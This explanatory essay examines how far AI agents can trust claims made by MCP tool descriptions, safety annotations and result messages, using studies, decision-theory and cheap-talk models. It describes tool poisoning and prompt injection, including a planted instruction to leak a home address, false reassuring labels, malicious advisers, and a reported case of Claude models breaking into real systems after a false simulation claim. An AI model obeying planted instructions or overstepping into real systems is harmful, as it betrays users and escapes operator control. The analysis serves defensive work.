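# When an agent should believe an environment's own claims about what its actions do

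## What does an environment tell an agent about its actions?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through other software and using the outcome to choose the next one. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. The agent's environment is everything outside the model that its actions can change or that supplies it with information, such as files, databases, websites, bank accounts and the people who receive its emails. A language model on its own only produces text, so it acts on the environment through tools, which are pieces of software that run at the model's request, for example to search a calendar or send a payment. The request, called a tool call, consists of the tool's name and the values ("arguments") that the tool needs.

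An agent rarely observes the effects of a tool call directly. It receives text about them, and somebody wrote either that text or the program that generates it. The text can be wrong, and if the agent believes it, the agent will plan its next steps from false beliefs about what it has done.

### How a tool call works

Many applications connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a desktop chat program or a code editor. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the host. It may run on the user's machine or a remote one, and whoever writes and runs it is the tool provider.

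According to the introductory guide to the Model Context Protocol, the host requests a list of tools from each connected server and combines the lists into one registry for the model. When the model calls a tool, the host intercepts the call and routes it to the right server. The server runs its code, and the host adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it.

The standard's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather tool as its example. The tool's entry in the list has a name, `get_weather`, a one-line description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema requiring a city name or zip code. When the model calls the tool with "New York", it receives only a short text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies, and an `isError` field set to false.

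*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that, besides fetching the weather, saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have harmless reasons for this, such as improving later recommendations. But the description, the call and the result could be identical with or without the extra code, so a model could not tell from them which version of the tool it had used.

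Reading a tool's code would show what the tool does, but the model normally can't read it. Hosts pass the provider's description to the model word for word, and *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this description the model's sole basis for choosing a tool and working out what it does. If the server is remote, the code is on the provider's machine, where the user can't read it either. If the server is local, the user could read the code, but the protocol doesn't compare it with the description.

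The Model Context Protocol's architecture also restricts what each server receives. The host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the context it needs, so the weather provider should get the city but not the reason for the trip. This limits what a remote server can store or pass on. It protects less against local servers, which, as Li and colleagues point out, typically run with broad privileges on the user's computer.

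### Claims before, during and after an action

An agent first receives descriptions of its tools. The provider may also attach tool annotations, which are optional labels that mark a tool as read-only, destructive (it may delete or overwrite data), idempotent (repeating the same call changes nothing further) or in contact with outside systems. A developer who thinks of `get_weather` as a lookup might well label it read-only, but the label would be false because the code writes to the usage history. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol call all these labels hints and warn that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files.

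Some systems also forecast what a particular action would do. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list price quotes and "dry runs" (trial executions that stop short of the real effect) among the ways to learn about an effect before it happens. A simulator also provides a forecast, by predicting the state of the environment after the action. Forecasts can fail even when everybody is honest and careful. An airline may raise the fare between the quote and the purchase. A dry run of the weather tool might skip the analytics code, and so not reveal that the real call sends anything out.

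The result message that follows an action is another claim about its effect, not an observation of it. Trofimov and Novikov separate the effect from the report of it in their model of agent workflows, where an effect either occurred or did not, and "unknown" describes the state of the software waiting for an answer. The appendix to *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent must send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The payment service returns a generic server error for the first payment even though the money has gone through, and it would have returned the same error if the money had not. In one run, the agent looked up its past payments, found the $200 and moved on to the other seven people. In another, it restarted the payments from the first coworker without checking and paid him twice.

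False success messages also hurt performance. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested agents in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. For one step of each task, it independently varied whether the step's effect was present and whether the message reported success or failure. When the effect was present, agents completed 48.85% of tasks after a success message and 38.46% after a failure message. When it was absent, they completed 28.46% after a success message and 45.38% after a failure message. Compared with a failure message, a success message raised the completion rate by about 10 percentage points when it was true and lowered it by about 17 when it was false. The results pool 1,040 runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the uncertainty intervals are wide, so the direction of the two effects is more certain than their size.

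A reward is a numerical claim about the agent's behaviour. During training or testing, a grading program scores that behaviour, and the observed reward (the score the agent receives) can differ from the true reward (the score its behaviour deserves). In the double payment case, for example, the task's evaluator checked who had received money and whether each payment was for $200, and the duplicate passed both checks. Likewise, a grader that compared only the weather agent's answer with the correct temperature would give full marks for a correct answer, whatever the tool did with the query.

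Finally, an operator can make a claim about the whole setting, such as "this is a simulation", which changes how the agent interprets all the other claims. The weather tool's analytics event reaches nobody if the tool runs in a sealed test environment, but it goes to a real company if the operator is mistaken. Such a mistake can have much more serious consequences. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises, after being wrongly told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access.

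### When is a declaration complete?

It helps to treat effects as sets. Let $D$ be the set of declared effects, meaning everything that the provider, the interface or the operator has told the agent the action does. Let $A$ be the set of actual effects, meaning everything the action changes in the world, whether or not anyone reports it. The declaration is complete when

$$A \subseteq D,$$

that is, when every actual effect is in the declared set. The undeclared side effects are whatever is left over, $A \setminus D$. For the weather tool:

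- $D$ = {fetch the weather}
- $A$ = {fetch the weather, save the city, update the profile, send an analytics event}

Three effects fall outside $D$, so the declaration is incomplete.

This simplifies the definition that Shi and colleagues use. They separate a tool's function (what it is for) from its effects on the surroundings, and they count a tool as inconsistent if

$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}),$$

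where $\Phi$ stands for functions and $\Psi$ for effects. The functions have to match exactly, while the effects only have to stay within what the provider disclosed. That asymmetry seems right. A warning that a tool "may write to a log" is still a fair warning on a day when it writes nothing, whereas a promised feature that does not exist is a defect.

Completeness alone is easy to achieve, though. A provider could declare that the tool may change, delete or transmit anything. $A \subseteq D$ would hold trivially, and the agent would learn nothing. MCP's defaults come close to this. If a tool has no annotations, the host should assume that the tool may modify and destroy data, that repeating a call is unsafe and that the tool reaches outside systems. A declaration is useful for planning only if it is also reasonably tight, with few declared effects that never occur.

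The definition also leaves some judgement calls. Effects depend on the arguments and on the state of the world (the weather tool might update a profile only when the user has logged in). A complete description therefore has to cover every effect that some call could have, and one run without undisclosed effects is weak evidence that it does. Deciding what counts as an effect also takes judgement. Every call uses some processor time, so Shi and colleagues count resource use only above a threshold. They count outgoing data as a leak only if it is sensitive and goes to an outside recipient, but it can be hard to say whether something like a city name is sensitive. A single query about New York reveals very little, while a year of queries may show where somebody has been travelling.

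### Omission, overstatement and falsehood

Descriptions can depart from the facts in several ways, which the weather tool can illustrate.

| Mismatch | Relation between the sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | $A$ contains effects that are not in $D$ | The description covers the forecast; the code also saves the city |
| Overstatement | $D$ contains effects that are not in $A$ | The description promises forecasts and storm alerts; the code has no alerts |
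| Outright falsehood | $D$ and $A$ have nothing in common | The description promises a forecast; the code looks up exchange rates |

Shi and colleagues found the exchange-rate tool in a survey of 19,200 tools, about a tenth of which had some mismatch between description and code. The survey also includes an example of omission, a tool whose provider says it saves generated code to a file but doesn't mention that it also changes the file's permissions. Overstatement can be the most dangerous of the three when it concerns a safeguard. One provider says its trading tool will ask for the user's explicit approval before placing an order, but the code places the order immediately. The promise gives an agent that would otherwise have checked with the user a reason not to. A single tool can also fit more than one category. One provider advertises its PDF converter as local, but the tool uploads the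 document to an outside service, so the description both makes a false promise and omits the upload.

Li and colleagues construct a more extreme example. According to its description, a tool looks up a user's profile, but its code deletes the user's record and returns the status "ok". The description and the result message agree, but their agreement is no evidence that either is accurate, because both come from the same provider.

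None of these definitions includes intent. Many mismatches are honest errors, as when a developer changes the code but forgets to update the description, or describes a feature that hasn't been built yet. The common Python kit for building MCP servers can also automatically turn a programmer's comment in the code into the tool's description, so the author may never have thought of it as a promise to anyone. Statements about the setting can also be honest mistakes. Anthropic attributed its false assurance about internet access to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the exercises. In other cases, a provider deliberately writes a reassuring description to hide what the code does.

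An agent making a single call can face the same consequences whether the provider is careless or dishonest. The difference matters when the agent looks for further evidence. A careless provider has no reason to falsify the result message or the logs, so they may well expose the error, but a dishonest provider controls both and can make them match its false claim.

### False claims and planted instructions

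A false claim about an action's effects is different from a planted instruction, although both can appear in the same text. In prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. When the commands are in a tool's description, the attack is called tool poisoning. For example, the description of `get_weather` might contain an instruction to include the user's home address in every query, and a model that followed it would be working for the attacker. If the description instead contained a false claim that the tool stores nothing, the model would still be working for its user, but with a mistaken belief about what the tool does.

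Defences against one do not necessarily work against the other. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Claude should treat instructions inside tool results, documents and search results as information, not commands. A model that follows this rule will ignore the sentence about the home address. The rule doesn't help with the promise to store nothing, because the promise isn't a command. The model can correctly treat it as information and still end up believing something false.

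An attacker can sometimes succeed with a false claim alone, without giving the agent an order. For example, someone who wants an agent to place trades without asking its user can promise that an approval prompt will appear, as the provider of the trading tool did.

### Believing too readily and doubting too much

An agent that believes an environment's claims too readily can send the user's queries to a company the user has never heard of, or build the rest of its work on a payment that never arrived. But an agent that doubts too much cannot work. If it demanded proof of every effect before calling a weather tool, it would never get the forecast, and most of the checks it could run are themselves tool calls, whose descriptions and result messages would also need checking.

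Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, but should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. Anthropic also says that excessive caution has real downsides and is not a safe default.

Both errors seem to show up in the AppWorld experiment. When agents received a success message but the step's effect was missing, they repeated the step in 52.69% of runs, so in almost half of those runs they did not redo work that still needed doing. When the effect was already there, they repeated the step in 10.38% of runs. Repeating a step is only a rough sign of disbelief, since an agent can check in other ways or repeat a step for no good reason. The harm from a needless repeat also depends on the action. Setting an alarm's snooze time twice does no harm, but the second payment in the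 coworker case cost the user $200.

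## When is it rational to believe a claim about effects?

A claim about an action's effects is evidence, and its weight depends on how often the provider would make the same claim if it were false. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. Let $U$ mean that a tool is unsafe, and let "safe" mean that its provider calls it safe. Then

$$P(U \mid \text{"safe"}) = \frac{P(\text{"safe"} \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(\text{"safe"} \mid U)\,P(U) + P(\text{"safe"} \mid \text{not }U)\,P(\text{not }U)}.$$

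Suppose that 10% of tools are unsafe, and that an honest but fallible labelling process gives the label "safe" to 95% of safe tools and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 tools, 855 of the 900 safe ones get the label, as do 20 of the 100 unsafe ones. An agent that picks a tool with the label therefore has a 20 in 875 chance, or about 2.3%, of getting an unsafe one, compared with 10% if it ignored the labels. Among the 125 tools without the label, 64% are unsafe.

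Now suppose the provider labels all 1,000 tools safe. Since 100 of them are unsafe, the chance of harm is still 10%. The agent reads the same label as in the first case but learns nothing from it, because an unsafe tool was just as likely to get the label as a safe one.

An agent usually doesn't know which kind of provider it is dealing with. If half of the tools come from the honest process and half from providers that call everything safe, a "safe" label leaves a 6.4% chance of harm. This assumes that both halves contain equally many unsafe tools, though the second half probably contains more. If half of all the tools were unsafe, even a "safe" label from the honest process would leave about a 17% chance of harm.

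### Act, check or abstain

What the agent should do with such a probability depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim "this is safe" is false. If the claim is true, acting on it brings a benefit $b$. If it is false, acting brings a net loss $L$. Abstaining brings nothing either way. The expected value of acting is $(1-p)b - pL$, which is above zero only if

$$p < \frac{b}{b+L}.$$

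The agent may also be able to check the claim before acting. Suppose that a check always gives the right answer and reduces the agent's payoff by $c$, whatever the result. If the agent acts only when the claim turns out to be true, its expected payoff is $(1-p)b - c$. This is better than acting without checking if the expected loss it prevents, $pL$, is greater than $c$. It is better than abstaining if $(1-p)b > c$.

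Suppose $p$ = 2.8%, $b$ = 1, $L$ = 100 and $c$ = 0.1. The 2.8% is the share of tools in Shi and colleagues' survey whose main fault was an undeclared side effect. It is only illustrative, because many such effects would cause losses much smaller than 100. With these numbers, the agent should act blindly rather than abstain only if $p$ is below 1/101, or about 1%. At 2.8%, acting blindly loses 1.83 on average, while checking gains 0.87. The honest label in the earlier example left a 2.3% chance of harm, which is also too high to justify acting blindly.

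Changing one number at a time changes the answer:

| Loss $L$ | Cost of check $c$ | Act | Check | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | −1.83 | 0.87 | 0 | Check |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0 | Act |
| 100 | 1 | −1.83 | −0.03 | 0 | Abstain |

The probability that the claim is false is the same in every row, but whether the agent should believe the provider depends on whether the action is a weather lookup or a bank transfer.

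Doctors choose among the same three options. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and in between runs the test and follows the result. The agent can apply the same method to the probability that the claim is true. With the numbers in the table's first row, it should act without checking above 99.9%, abstain below 10% and check in between.

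Real checks make mistakes, and Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds account for a test's reliability and risks. Suppose the agent's check never rejects a true claim but catches only half of the false ones. After a pass, the probability that the claim is false is still 1.4%, which is above the 1% limit. The agent should abstain whether the tool passes or fails, so it shouldn't run the check. To be worth running here, the check would have to catch about 69% of false claims. In a similar medical example from the National Academies Press, an abnormal exercise test puts the probability of disease at 98% and a normal one puts it at 76%. Many doctors would skip the test because they would make the same decision either way.

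The rule treats a loss of 100 as a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1. A user who could not recover from the loss would want a stricter limit than $b/(b+L)$.

### Talk that costs nothing

In the labelling example, the honest process missed a fifth of the unsafe tools by mistake, while the other provider called every tool safe regardless of what it knew. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025), a psychology paper on how people judge what others tell them, similarly separates a speaker's competence from the speaker's motives. Motives are harder to allow for because a provider can adapt its claims to whatever the agent is inclined to believe.

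Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself leave the sender worse off and the sender can send it whether or not it is true. Most tool descriptions fit this definition. If agents called tools more often when the description included the word "safe", a provider that earned a fee for every call and bore none of the harm would use the word for unsafe tools too. Agents that understood this would ignore the word. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) states the general result that if the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions, the message carries no information in any equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone).

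Few providers are that indifferent. Many would lose something if a customer came to harm, so their interests partly match the agent's. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the sender in such cases reports only a range in which the truth lies. The ranges can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer, according to Wolitzky's notes.

For example, suppose a tool's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent wants to give the tool a share of its work equal to that quality. The provider knows the quality and wants the share to be 0.1 higher. Exact figures cannot be credible, because the provider would inflate them if the agent took them at face value. But the provider can credibly report whether the quality is below or above 0.3. The agent then gives the tool a share equal to the average of the reported range, which is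 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the quality is exactly 0.3, the provider wants a share of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Providers with worse tools therefore prefer to say "below", and those with better tools prefer to say "above", so neither group has a reason to lie.

With a bias of 0.1, the provider can credibly use at most two grades. With a bias of 0.01 it can use up to seven, and with a bias of 0.25 or more it can use none. So if a provider limited to two grades advertises a quality of 0.97, the agent has reason to believe only that the tool is in the upper range.

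A provider that only wants a sale can still be believable when it compares its own products. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller profits equally from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. If the values of the goods and of the buyer's alternative are all random between 0 and 1, an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. An agent could likewise believe a provider about which of its two tools suits a job better, while doubting its claim that both are safe. But if one tool earned the provider slightly more, it would have a reason to recommend that one every time.

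### What silence means

Some claims can be checked. For example, any jeweller could confirm the weight a diamond seller states. The interesting question is then what buyers should conclude when a seller doesn't state the weight.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can leave a box unlabeled or write a minimum on it, such as "at least six", but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and hold the seller to the label. A buyer who reads "at least six" should expect exactly six, because if the box held seven, the seller would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should expect an unlabeled box to be empty. Buyers assume the worst quality that fits what the seller disclosed, so the seller does best by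 disclosing everything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who holds data about a product, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". In his proof, the salesman can always disclose everything, so whatever he chooses to report must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full facts would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. But a rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high either, and the salesman gains nothing by holding back.

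The argument implies that an agent should suspect a tool provider who could easily prove that the tool sends no data out but hasn't done so. This conclusion depends on the agent knowing that the provider has such proof. Milgrom points out that his buyer can detect when the salesman is concealing something, but a tool's provider may be silent because it never checked or didn't know that anyone would ask. Shi and colleagues collected 19,200 tools, of which 2,170 had no description, and suggest that some developers don't understand how the software kit produces descriptions.

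A lack of proof that a tool is safe is still evidence that it is unsafe, but weaker evidence, when some safe tools lack proof for innocent reasons. Suppose again that 10% of tools are unsafe, that no unsafe tool comes with proof of safety, and that 30% of the safe ones lack it too because their developers never thought of it. A tool without proof then has a 27% chance of being unsafe, which is well above 10% but far from the certainty that Grossman's buyer would have.

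MCP's cautious defaults for unlabelled tools resemble the buyer's scepticism, but MCP labels are not proofs, so a provider can avoid those defaults as easily with a false label as with a true one.

### Guarantees and reputations

Grossman also considers qualities that a seller cannot prove. A buyer can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but can see whether it breaks down. A warranty against breakdowns is cheap for the maker of a good car and expensive for the maker of a bad one, so buyers have reason to distrust a seller who offers less than a full warranty.

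A tool provider could similarly promise to pay for any damage. A provider that knows its tool causes damage of 100 on one call in twenty would expect the promise to cost it 5 per call. A provider with a harmless tool could make the same promise for almost nothing. But users can only claim for damage they notice. A car that won't start is obvious, whereas a user may never find out that a tool has copied a document to somebody else's server.

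Reputation can do similar work without a contract. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, describes the mechanism in an earlier model by Klein and Leffler: customers pay more than the cost of production, so a seller has future profits to protect and keeps quality high. A simple version shows what this requires. Let a false claim bring the provider a one-off gain $G$, let $q$ be the chance that customers find out, and let $V$ be the future profit that the provider would then lose. Honesty pays if

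$$qV > G.$$

With $G$ = 50 and $V$ = 1,000, customers need to catch only 5% of false claims. But $V$ is small if a provider can reopen under a new name, and $q$ may be close to zero if the false claim concerns a hidden side effect. A reputation for accurate weather forecasts is therefore weak evidence about what a tool does with its customers' data, because customers discover bad forecasts but have little chance of discovering misuse of their data.

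*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. In between, a sender can lie but faces some penalty for it. Most tool providers are probably in between, closer to one end or the other depending on the claim.

### Why a warning is easier to believe than a reassurance

A provider that profits from calls to its tools has a reason to label any of them "this is safe". It has no such reason to write "this is destructive", because that will put some customers off. It can therefore be rational to believe the provider's warnings without believing its reassurances.

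Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 tools are unsafe. The providers are not very honest and put a warning on only 100 of the unsafe tools. They also mistakenly put one on 9 of the 9,000 safe tools, and they describe all other tools as safe. A warning then raises the probability that a tool is unsafe from 10% to 92% (100/109), while a description of the tool as safe lowers it only to 9.1% (900/9,891).

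The theory of cheap talk has a counterpart to this. Wolitzky notes that when a sender wants the receiver to think well of a product, it seems natural that the sender can credibly "confess" to the lowest possible quality, because nobody with a better product would want to say that.

The stakes also give an agent a reason to heed warnings, separate from their credibility. The agent loses $b$, the benefit of the action, if it wrongly believes a warning, but $L$ if it wrongly believes a reassurance. When $L$ is a hundred times $b$, acting without checking is a mistake even if the chance of harm after a warning is only 2%.

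The asymmetry depends on the speaker losing something by giving the warning, and that is not always so:

- A provider that fears complaints may put "may delete data" on every tool it makes. The warning then tells the agent as little as a universal "safe" would.
- A competitor gains from describing somebody else's tool as dangerous. So does an attacker who wants an agent to stay away from a backup program or a virus scanner.
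- Sometimes destruction is what the customer wants. A user who asks an agent to erase medical records is looking for a tool that "permanently deletes all copies", so for that tool the phrase is an advertisement, and a careless provider may write it when the code only hides the files.
- A provider may admit to something minor, such as keeping a log, in order to look frank while it hides something worse. The admission can be perfectly true. The mistake would be to take it as a complete list.

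So the agent has to ask what this particular speaker gains if the agent believes this particular statement. A gloomy tone is not enough.

### How language models treat interested claims

The economic results describe listeners who understand the speaker's motives. Tests of language models have found much more credulous behaviour.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) gave models pairs of tools that were identical except for their descriptions. One description had an added sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged the model to call it whenever possible. With the order of the tools balanced, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool with the added sentence in 78.3% of cases and the other in 10.5%. A claim that the tool was "actively maintained" also gave it more than four times as much use. Neither claim came with evidence, and any provider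 could have added them without effort, whether or not they were true. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and choosing between two identical tools does no harm, but the result shows how much a provider stood to gain from an unsupported claim.

Newer models have similar trouble with advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites with viruses, picking the best of several online listings while avoiding a scam, and choosing the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer and was instructed either to help or to mislead. The tested model saw GPT-5's messages only as suggestions from an outside adviser.

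Working alone, the agents solved roughly 70% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this by about 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by about 41. Yet when asked to rate the suggested action from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (ideal), the models gave malicious suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could judge the advice but didn't, because they trusted the adviser too readily. That seems plausible, although asking for a rating may itself prompt a model to think harder. The study also used only 24 tasks, and an adviser who knows the right answer is more dangerous than most tool providers.

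They also built a "vigilance harness", which keeps the advice away from the model's own reasoning. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends. A second rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action as if there had been no advice. The harness keeps a running estimate, $\lambda$, of how useful the adviser is. From the rating $v$, it calculates the probability $P$ that the adviser is benevolent by Bayes' rule, using $(1+v)/2$ as the likelihood of the rating under a benevolent adviser and $(1-v)/2$ under a malicious one. It then moves part of the way towards that figure:

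$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,|v|\,(P - \lambda).$$

If the adviser and the agent disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when $\lambda$ is greater than $\tau$, an estimate of how well the agent does alone.

The harness recovered about 36 of the 41 points lost to malicious advice. A simple warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18. Both also reduced the benefit of good advice, the harness by 17 points and the warning by 16. The formula helps explain the harness's reduction. With the researchers' settings, $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so a suggestion with a high rating of 0.8 raises $\lambda$ only to 0.66, and an agent with a $\tau$ of 0.7 would still ignore it. Losing some of the benefit of good advice may be acceptable where bad advice leads to a virus, but it would not be worthwhile if nearly all advisers were honest and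 mistakes did little harm.

### Does a hearer need independent grounds?

All these calculations start from an estimate of the source's reliability, and an agent may have nothing to base one on. Philosophers have long argued about what a hearer may believe in that position. They disagree about how and when people learn from what others tell them, but as Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony*, hardly any of them deny that people do.

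Reductionists such as David Hume and Elizabeth Fricker hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Otherwise, they argue, gullibility would count as rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a person who finds a notebook dropped by visiting aliens and reads, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The person has no particular reason to doubt the report, but also no reason to think that aliens write true things in notebooks, and believing it seems irrational.

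Non-reductionists such as Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge think that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is some reason for doubt. They object that the reductionist's demand is impossible to meet. To check Alice's word, a hearer might ask Bill, but then somebody has to vouch for Bill, and the chain either never ends or returns to Alice. No one has time to confirm much of history or medicine in person. And a traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to believe the answer.

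The best reply for the reductionists is to require a hearer to show only that this speaker is reliable on this subject, not that testimony in general is reliable. The hearer can often do that without asking anyone else. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer can go and look. Hearers usually have some evidence about strangers too. For example, a passer-by has little to gain from sending a tourist the wrong way.

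Non-reductionists' best reply to the charge of gullibility is that trust by default need not be blind. Some of them require the hearer to watch for signs of unreliability and to be ready to withdraw belief if any appear. This requirement works well for the crooked salesman but less well for the alien notebook, because nobody knows what signs of unreliability to look for in an alien's writing. One hybrid view holds that the speaker must actually be reliable, while the hearer needs only enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational.

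The two camps would often agree about an agent's tools. Both could accept the output of a program with a long public record, and both would count an obvious profit motive against a claim. They would disagree about an unknown provider with no visible motive, and here the reductionists seem to have the better case. Reid defends default trust on the grounds that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe others and to sense when somebody is not to be trusted. That offers little support for trusting a description that a software kit copied from a programmer's comment. The experiments by Robinson and colleagues also suggest that language models don't reliably use whatever sense they have of when to distrust an adviser. The regress remains a difficulty, since most of an agent's checks are tool calls too. But a local reductionist needs only some evidence outside the provider's control,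 such as a bank's own record of a payment.

An agent can also fully accept the non-reductionist view of testimony and still refuse to act on a claim. Suppose it is entitled to believe a stranger's "this is safe", and its confidence of 97.2% is exactly right. If acting gains 1 when the claim is true and loses 100 when it is false, the agent should still check first.

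## What do safety labels on tools say, and who acts on them?

Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are four labels that a provider may set to true or false. A host can use them to decide whether to ask the user before a tool call, which is hard to do from a paragraph of description. MCP's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines the labels, and a March 2026 post on the MCP blog suggests how a host might respond when each is true.

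| Label | Meaning if true | If missing, assume | Possible response to "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add to them | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments changes nothing further | False | Retry after a failure |
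| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Treat the output with suspicion |

A tool labeled read-only must not create, update or delete data in any system. The other definitions are looser. "Outside" may mean outside the user's computer or outside the company's network, depending on where the server runs. The opposite of a destructive change is an "additive" one, and a bank transfer arguably just adds an entry to a ledger, so a developer could sincerely label a payment tool non-destructive even though the user may never get the money back.

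A label also applies to the whole tool, not to each call. If a tool can either read or delete files, depending on an argument, its provider has to label it destructive. A host that acts on the label will then warn the user even when the call only reads a file.

A host that follows the defaults already assumes that an unlabelled tool is destructive, so `destructiveHint: true` gives it no reason to behave differently. Only labels that mark a tool as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent or closed to the outside can do that. A provider with something to gain would use these reassuring labels whether or not they were true.

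### The dispute over trust

The designers saw this problem before the labels entered the standard in March 2025. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote during the review that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". (The client is the part of the host that talks to a server.) Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title, which is only a display name.

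As a compromise, the specification defines every label as a hint that clients are to distrust by default, but a client may rely more heavily on labels from a server it has reason to trust.

Hosmer's position is hard to fault for a server that someone has just found on the internet, since skipping a confirmation dialog makes sense only if the tool really is read-only. But a company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe their labels, and would be worse off if its software had to ignore them. The maintainers also suggest that a policy program could combine imperfect labels with other evidence, for example to block tools that contact outsiders once a session has accessed private data.

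The compromise works only if hosts can tell these two kinds of server apart. According to the same blog post, though, most clients trust any server the user has installed. A user who installs a server to get weather forecasts therefore also vouches for its labels, probably without having seen them.

The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated July 2026, still says that clients "must" treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. It says only that there "should" always be a human who can refuse a tool call, and that applications "should" show confirmation prompts. So a host that ignores every label and never asks the user anything violates only recommendations in this part of the standard.

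### Labels that hosts do not have yet

Some risks come from the combination of tools an agent has. A tool that searches email may be harmless by itself, but if the agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send data out, a stranger can plant an instruction that makes the agent look up private messages and pass them on. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Several proposals would add labels for such properties, so that a host could notice when all three are present and require approval from then on.

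Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. A group with members from several large companies formed to study them, but Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, allows it only to make recommendations. The charter lists four proposals as drafts, including one for "preflight checks", which would address the file tool's problem by letting a host query the server for the labels that apply to a particular call.

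None of this has reached the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July revision, does not mention behaviour labels. In August the maintainers published a Model Context Protocol roadmap with five priority areas, none of them about such labels, and warned that proposals outside those areas would wait longer. By the November update, they had moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and older proposals needed a sponsor and a place in the review queue. Hosts will therefore probably have only the original four labels until at least spring 2027.

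The maintainers now ask whether each proposed label is a hint or a contract. They argue that if a label is useful only when it is true, software such as network controls or a sandbox should enforce the property instead. The test is sensible, but `readOnlyHint` seems to fail it, at least in its main suggested use of skipping a confirmation.

Even if all four labels were true, they wouldn't give an agent all the information it needs. In the coworker case, the agent received an error after a payment had gone through. It needed to know whether it could safely pay again, how to check what had happened and how to reverse a duplicate payment. `idempotentHint` covers only the first point. As Trofimov and Novikov observe, it doesn't supply an idempotency key, a reference number that lets a service recognise a repeated request, and no label covers checking an outcome or undoing it.

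### How many tools carry labels?

Trofimov and Novikov also counted the labels in use. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a tool list from each of its 9,234 remote servers. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. They didn't call any of the tools, so their census shows what providers declare but not whether the declarations are true.

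Of all the tools, 74.0% had at least one safety label and 61.7% had all four. A single publisher raised both figures by putting all four labels on every one of its tools, which made up 45.0% of the total. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one label and 30.3% had all four.

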